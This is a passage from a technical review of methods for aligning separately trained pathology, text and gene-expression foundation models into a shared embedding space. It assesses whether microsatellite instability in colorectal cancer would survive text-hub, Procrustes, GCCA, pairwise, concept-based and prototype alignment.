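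Other projects keep the pretrained embeddings and combine them in a predictor. Song (2025) did this with data from The Cancer Genome Atlas in *Multimodal Cancer Modeling in the Age of Foundation Model Embeddings* and found that including pathology report text helped. *Continually Evolved Multimodal Foundation Models for Cancer Prognosis* (2025) combines slides with 9,523 reports and with embeddings from BulkRNABert, an expression model for bulk samples. Better predictions from such combinations are not evidence of a shared concept and, if anything, suggest that each kind of data contributes something the others lack.

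*Genome-scale molecular profiling from routine histopathology with a multimodal pathology foundation model* describes Fuji, a model trained on slides, gene expression and mutational signatures, which are patterns of mutations that can point to their cause. Faulty mismatch repair leaves such patterns, so this combination is well suited to MSI. Like mSTAR, though, Fuji is trained on its different kinds of data jointly.

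A direct test could use the colorectal cancers in The Cancer Genome Atlas. The researcher would freeze an image model trained without text, a text model and an expression model, and remove the MSI result and related findings from the reports. They would then fit an MSI probe in each model on the same training patients and calculate the three pairwise correlations between probe scores in the same test patients, separately for tumours with and without MSI. They could also fit maps between the models on other patients and test whether an embedding mapped through all three models returns to its starting point.

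The main limit is the number of patients. Raju's colon cancer set from this collection has 301 patients, of whom 54 have MSI. Even if all 54 were available for testing, a correlation of 0.7 among them would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.53 to 0.81. Two such correlations constrain the third very little, so the researcher would have to measure it directly.

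## Methods for building a common space

Separately trained models don't share a common space, so researchers have to build one, and the method they choose affects which disease features remain. They can join every kind of data through text, fit all the models to one template, give each pair of models its own space, or align only a few chosen concepts. None of the studies below followed microsatellite instability (MSI) across images, text and gene expression, but the steps of each method suggest what would happen to it.

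### Joining everything through text

A hub modality is a kind of data to which researchers align all the others, instead of aligning those with one another. Text is the obvious hub in medicine because most images come with a report. *Multimodal Medical Image Binding via Shared Text Embeddings* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents M3Bind, which uses text to link chest X-rays, CT scans, retinal photographs, pathology images and electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity).

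They began with five models, each trained contrastively on text and one of these kinds of data. M3Bind adjusts the models through small added matrices. Leaving out the weights that balance large and small datasets, it minimises

Σ (image–text loss of each model) + λ Σ ‖T_a − T_b‖²

Here T_a and T_b are the embeddings that two of the text encoders produce for the same text. The first term keeps each image's embedding close to that of its own report, and the second keeps T_a and T_b close to each other. A single new text encoder then learns to replace all five. The method needs text for every kind of image, but it doesn't need different kinds of image from the same patient.

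Joining the models did little harm to their existing performance. On four pathology datasets, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original pathology model's. M3Bind was much less successful at matching different kinds of image. Given a chest X-ray, it ranked the same patient's ECG first 1.8% of the time and in the top ten 17.3% of the time. A version of the earlier model MedBind trained directly on pairs of X-rays and ECGs reached 12.9% and 55.4%.

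Liu and colleagues consider this comparison unfair because MedBind was trained on pairs from the same collection. That probably explains part of the gap, but direct pairs also contain information missing from reports. M3Bind's results are close to those expected from random guessing among 55 ECGs (1.8% and 18.2%), so at best the text narrows the search to a group of similar patients.

The image encoder is likely to lose a feature that reports never mention, because that feature doesn't help match a slide to its report. Suppose two tumours differ in how closely the lymphocytes mix with the tumour cells, but their reports are identical. Both slides then have the same target in the common space, and separating them would move at least one away from it.

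The slide embeddings might keep the difference anyway, since M3Bind starts from pretrained models and changes them only slightly. But if an expression model were joined to the same hub, nothing would make it represent the difference along the same direction, because text is the only link between the two models.

The link between slides and text would probably capture MSI if the reports state the test result. The link between text and gene expression could still miss it, because the written descriptions there often come from research archives and may not mention MSI. Finer differences between tumours with MSI, such as the strength of the immune response, would carry over from slides to gene expression only if both kinds of text described them.

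### Fitting all the models at once

Generalised Procrustes alignment treats every model equally and needs no hub. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* describes the usual procedure, which starts from embeddings of the same samples in every model:

1. Centre each model's embeddings and give them all the same length, for example by adding zeros to the shorter ones.
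2. Average the models' embeddings of each sample to get a first template, G.
3. For each model, find the rotation or reflection Q that brings its embeddings X closest to G. If XᵀG = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, then Q = UVᵀ.
4. Replace G with the average of the rotated embeddings, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until G stops changing.

The procedure reduces the total squared distance to the template, Σ ‖XᵢQᵢ − G‖², until it reaches a local minimum. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) restricts the maps to rotations and reflections because, like GeoWarP's map, these preserve the distances and angles within each model. But they can't stretch a direction that one model represents weakly and another strongly. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight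 Merging* (2026) fits five language models to one template and finds that the rotations helped only at the final layer, where the models had converged.

In *MOSAIC*, Chanda and Madiraju (2026) tested this method on 12 pathology image models for tiles and six for whole slides. They reduced each model's embeddings to the 64 main directions of variation, then fitted the rotations and one scale factor per model. To test the result, they took a tile's embedding from one model and searched for the same tile among 5,000 embeddings from another.

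With Procrustes, the correct tile ranked first 60.4% of the time, compared with 0.02% by chance and 99.7% with generalised canonical correlation analysis (GCCA). GCCA also fits one linear map per model, but its maps can stretch, shrink and discard directions. The average cosine similarity between matching tiles was 0.670 with Procrustes and 0.962 with GCCA. However, Procrustes best preserved each model's own structure, keeping 74.4% of a tile's nearest neighbours.

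The weaker result may not be due entirely to the rotations. Before fitting them, Chanda and Madiraju kept only the directions along which each model's embeddings varied most, and these need not represent the same features in two models, whereas GCCA could search the full embeddings for directions that were correlated across models.

Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues (2026) report a similar trade-off in *Multi-Way Representation Alignment*. Generalised Procrustes gave a more consistent reference than separate maps between pairs of models, but it did worse than GCCA at retrieval. Their combined method builds the common space with Procrustes, then corrects the remaining mismatch in direction. This improved retrieval, but any correction beyond rotation weakens the guarantee that distances and angles are preserved.

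### What joint fitting keeps

Procrustes can lose MSI before the alignment begins, because the 64 directions kept may not include a feature that accounts for little of the variation between patients. If they do include MSI, the rotation can't remove it, but the models' MSI directions may still differ in the common space, since the fit depends mostly on the features that vary most.

GCCA adds up the share of a feature's variance that each model can predict linearly, with a small correction for stability. It then keeps the 64 uncorrelated features with the highest totals, even if they account for little variation. Suppose an image model predicts 40% of the variance in MSI, a text model 90% and an expression model 50%, for a total of 1.8 out of a possible 3. A hospital effect that each model predicts at 70% has a total of 2.1, so it would enter the common space before MSI. A feature that two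 models predict perfectly and the third can't predict at all would also enter before MSI, with a total of 2.0. A feature's presence in the common space therefore doesn't prove that every model represents it.

Chanda and Madiraju also measured how much information the shared space loses. They mapped each tile's embedding into the 64-dimensional shared space and then back into the original model's embedding space. The rebuilt embeddings explained 56.3% of the variance in the originals, and the correct tile ranked first in a search 80.7% of the time. When they mapped into a different model's embedding space instead, these figures fell to 39.3% and 47.0%. Much of the loss therefore comes from compressing the embeddings rather than from differences between models.

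GCCA had mixed effects on predictions. It raised the AUROC for PIK3CA mutations in colon cancer from about 61% with the best single model to about 69%, and for GATA3 mutations in breast cancer from about 55% to 63%. The shared space did worse than the best single model for TP53 mutations in lung and colon cancer. The 13 prediction tasks didn't include MSI.

Another of their results suggests that fine detail is harder to share across models. Average CKA among five models fell from 0.609 at low magnification to 0.553 at high magnification, so the models' representations were slightly more similar for tissue layout than for individual cells. Alignment might therefore preserve glands and pools of mucus better than scattered lymphocytes.

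Everything above concerns models of a single modality. Every image model can process the same tiles, so Chanda and Madiraju could fit their maps on 50,000 of them. Slide, text and expression models take different inputs, so fitting them jointly would require patients who each have a slide, a report and an expression profile. The colon cancer set that Raju used had only 301 patients. Rotations are better suited to such small samples because they have fewer parameters to fit. Once the main directions are fixed, a 64-dimensional rotation has 2,016 parameters, whereas an unconstrained linear map from a 1,536-dimensional embedding to 64 dimensions has 98,304.

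### A separate space for each pair

Because agreement between pairs doesn't guarantee agreement among all the models, another option is not to force everything into one space. Ghalkha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *SheafAlign*, give each pair of modalities its own comparison space. If h_A and h_B are the embeddings of one sample in modalities A and B, two linear maps project them into the space for that pair, and training penalises the disagreement

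‖P_AB h_A − P_BA h_B‖²

The penalty applies only to samples that have both modalities, so no patient needs data from all three. A contrastive loss in each comparison space prevents the maps from sending every sample to the same point. Other maps lead from the comparison space back to each modality, so an available modality can substitute for a missing one.

The argument for separate spaces is that a single space can hold only what all the modalities share. Ghalkha and colleagues express this as a limit on how much information about a task a common space can keep. The limit is strict only if matching embeddings become identical. Alignment is never perfect in practice, so some information not shared by all modalities usually remains, but training for closer agreement tends to remove it.

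Suppose slides and expression profiles both contain information about the immune response, and slides and reports both contain information about the amount of mucus. If each pair has its own common space, the comparison with gene expression can use one set of directions in the slide embedding and the comparison with text can use another. Directions that neither comparison uses can stay in the slide embedding without adding to the disagreement.

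Ghalkha and colleagues' method lets an embedding keep information specific to its modality but doesn't fully protect that information. The method trains the encoders along with the maps, and one term in the loss measures the error in reconstructing each embedding from another modality. An encoder can lower this error by dropping whatever the other modality can't predict. This couldn't happen with frozen foundation models, because only the maps would change.

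The tests of SheafAlign used camera images, distance and radio sensor data, and altered pictures of handwritten digits, but no medical data. On the digits, SheafAlign ranked the matching sample first about 20% more often than ImageBind, which uses images as the hub. On a set of camera and radio data, it did so over 10% more often. The digit test is easy because its three "modalities" are versions of the same picture, while slides and gene expression have much less in common.

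Aligning modalities in pairs requires a separate space and paired data for each pair, so three modalities need three spaces and ten need 45. It also produces a separate microsatellite instability (MSI) direction for each pair, and a researcher would still have to test whether these directions represent the same thing.

### Aligning only chosen concepts

Researchers interested in one disease may not need to align whole embeddings. *Bridging Radiology and Pathology Foundation Models via Concept-Based Multimodal Co-Adaptation* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes Concept Tuning and Fusing, a method that links a radiology model and a pathology model through written clinical concepts such as "tumour necrosis".

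A language model proposes a long list of concepts for each field. The method keeps 256 per field, choosing concepts that differ from one another and whose scores are informative about the patients' outcomes. An image's score for a concept is the cosine similarity between the image embedding and the concept's text embedding. The image and text encoders stay frozen, but training adds adjustable vectors in front of each concept's text. Some of these vectors depend on the patient's other image, so the score for "irregular margins" on a scan can change with what the slide shows. A small network makes the final prediction from all 512 scores.

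The method needs patients with both a scan and a slide, as well as outcome labels. For grading brain tumours, it had an AUROC of 90.3%, compared with 86.8% for the best competing method. For survival in stomach cancer, its C-index was 0.665, compared with 0.642 for the best competing method. The C-index is the probability that a model puts two patients' survival times in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5. The gain for stomach cancer is small compared with the standard deviation between data splits, which was about 0.06.

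With fixed concepts, which are the easiest to interpret, the C-index for stomach cancer was only 0.586. Tuning improved prediction but changed what the concepts measured. The median cosine similarity between a radiology concept's tuned and original embeddings was 0.633, an angle of about 51°. Chen and colleagues regard this as a moderate shift that preserves the meaning. Their claim is hard to judge without knowing how similar two different concepts normally are in the same space.

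The larger problem for a test of shared concepts is that the tuned scores are no longer independent. If the slide influences how the method scores the scan, agreement between the two scores may reflect only that influence. The two fields also have separate concept lists, so a concept need not appear in both.

Bhat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *PANDA*, align classes instead of written concepts. Their method improves a model of one main modality, such as slides, with training data from another, such as gene expression:

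1. Train encoders for both modalities together on the available pairs.
2. Average the second modality's embeddings within each class, such as patients with and without the disease. These averages are the class prototypes, and they stay fixed from then on.
3. Train the main encoder on all patients, paired or not, so that each embedding lies closer to the prototype of its own class than to the other one.

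After training, a prediction needs only the main modality. On lung cancer slides with RNA as the second modality, the C-index for survival rose from 0.460 to 0.550, and the AUROC for two-year survival rose from 59.3% to 62.8%. Neither gain was statistically significant (p = 0.059 and 0.146), and the initial C-index was worse than chance (0.5).

The main tests used brain scans to detect Alzheimer's disease. Adding prototypes from cognitive tests and another type of scan raised the AUROC from 78.9% to 85.1%. Adding prototypes from the handwriting of 174 people who weren't in the brain scan study brought it to 86.8%. With a stronger image network, the scans alone gave 88.1% and all the prototypes together added only 1.2 points.

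Bhat and colleagues also found that accuracy held up when they calculated the prototypes for the cognitive tests and the second type of scan from only 5% of the pairs. But they reused encoders already trained on all the pairs, so this doesn't show that the whole method would work with only 5%.

The handwriting result shows that such a gain may reveal little about shared biology. Apart from orientation, one pair of prototypes can differ from another only in the angle between its two points. Handwriting prototypes may therefore help mainly by giving the network two well-separated targets. A simple control would be to replace them with two random points separated by the same angle.

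Bhat and colleagues tried a version that explicitly matched the angle between the prototypes, and it reached 87.7%. A control with the same extra training but no matching did about as well, which gives some reason to doubt that the matching helped.

### Does the MSI direction survive?

If the map into a common space is linear, a researcher can trace an MSI probe back to each original model, as in probe transfer. For a map P and a probe direction v in the common space, the matching direction in the original model is Pᵀv. The researcher can score test patients along Pᵀv and compare the result with a probe fitted directly on that model. If the two AUROCs are similar and the scores correlate strongly among tumours of the same MSI status, the common space has preserved that model's MSI direction. If the traced direction predicts MSI status in the text model but not in the image model, the common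 space represents MSI only for text.

| Method | Data needed | Would MSI survive? | Can researchers trace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text hub (M3Bind) | Each modality paired with text | If the texts on both sides mention it | Only to the adjusted encoders, which may differ from the originals |
| Generalised Procrustes | The same patients in every modality | If it is among each model's main directions of variation | Yes, by reversing the rotation |
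| GCCA | The same patients in every modality | If the models together predict it well enough | Yes, although part of each embedding is lost |
| Separate comparison spaces (SheafAlign) | Some patients for each pair | Separately for each pair that shares it | Yes, if the models stay frozen |
| Tuned concepts (Concept Tuning and Fusing) | Patients with both modalities, and labels | If it is on the concept lists | Poorly, because one modality changes the other's scores |
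| Class prototypes (PANDA) | Class labels in each modality, and usually some pairs | Yes, because the labels put it there | Only to an encoder that learned from those labels |

For a study of microsatellite instability (MSI) in frozen models, separate comparison spaces look like the safest starting point because they need the least patient overlap between datasets and leave the original embeddings unchanged. If enough patients have all three kinds of data, generalized canonical correlation analysis (GCCA) can then test whether one space serves all the models. In both cases, the researcher should fit the maps without MSI labels and mask the MSI results in the reports. Class prototypes would most easily separate tumours with MSI from the rest in every model, but this separation would come from the labels.

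### Why better prediction isn't evidence of a shared concept

A combined model can improve because one modality holds information that the others lack, as with the cancer predictors that combine several kinds of data. Flannery, DeSilvio and colleagues (2025), in *Information-driven Fusion of Pathology Foundation Models for Enhanced Disease Characterization*, suggest that their method of combining pathology models works by reducing the information the models have in common while keeping signals specific to certain diseases and tissues. If so, some of the improvement comes from information the models don't share.

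A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose an image score and an expression score each separate tumours with and without MSI by one within-group standard deviation, which gives an AUROC of 76% for either score alone. The AUROC of their sum depends on how strongly the two scores correlate among tumours of the same MSI status:

| Correlation within each group | AUROC of the combined score |
|---|---|
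| 1 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 79% |
| 0 | 84% |

The combined score is most accurate when the models' scores are correlated only through MSI status. Combining two models that rank the tumours identically does not improve accuracy.

A gain doesn't show that the models represent different things either. Adding together two noisy measurements of the same immune response would also produce a gain, because some of the noise would cancel out. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by applying the earlier noise correction, using two slides and two RNA samples from each tumour.
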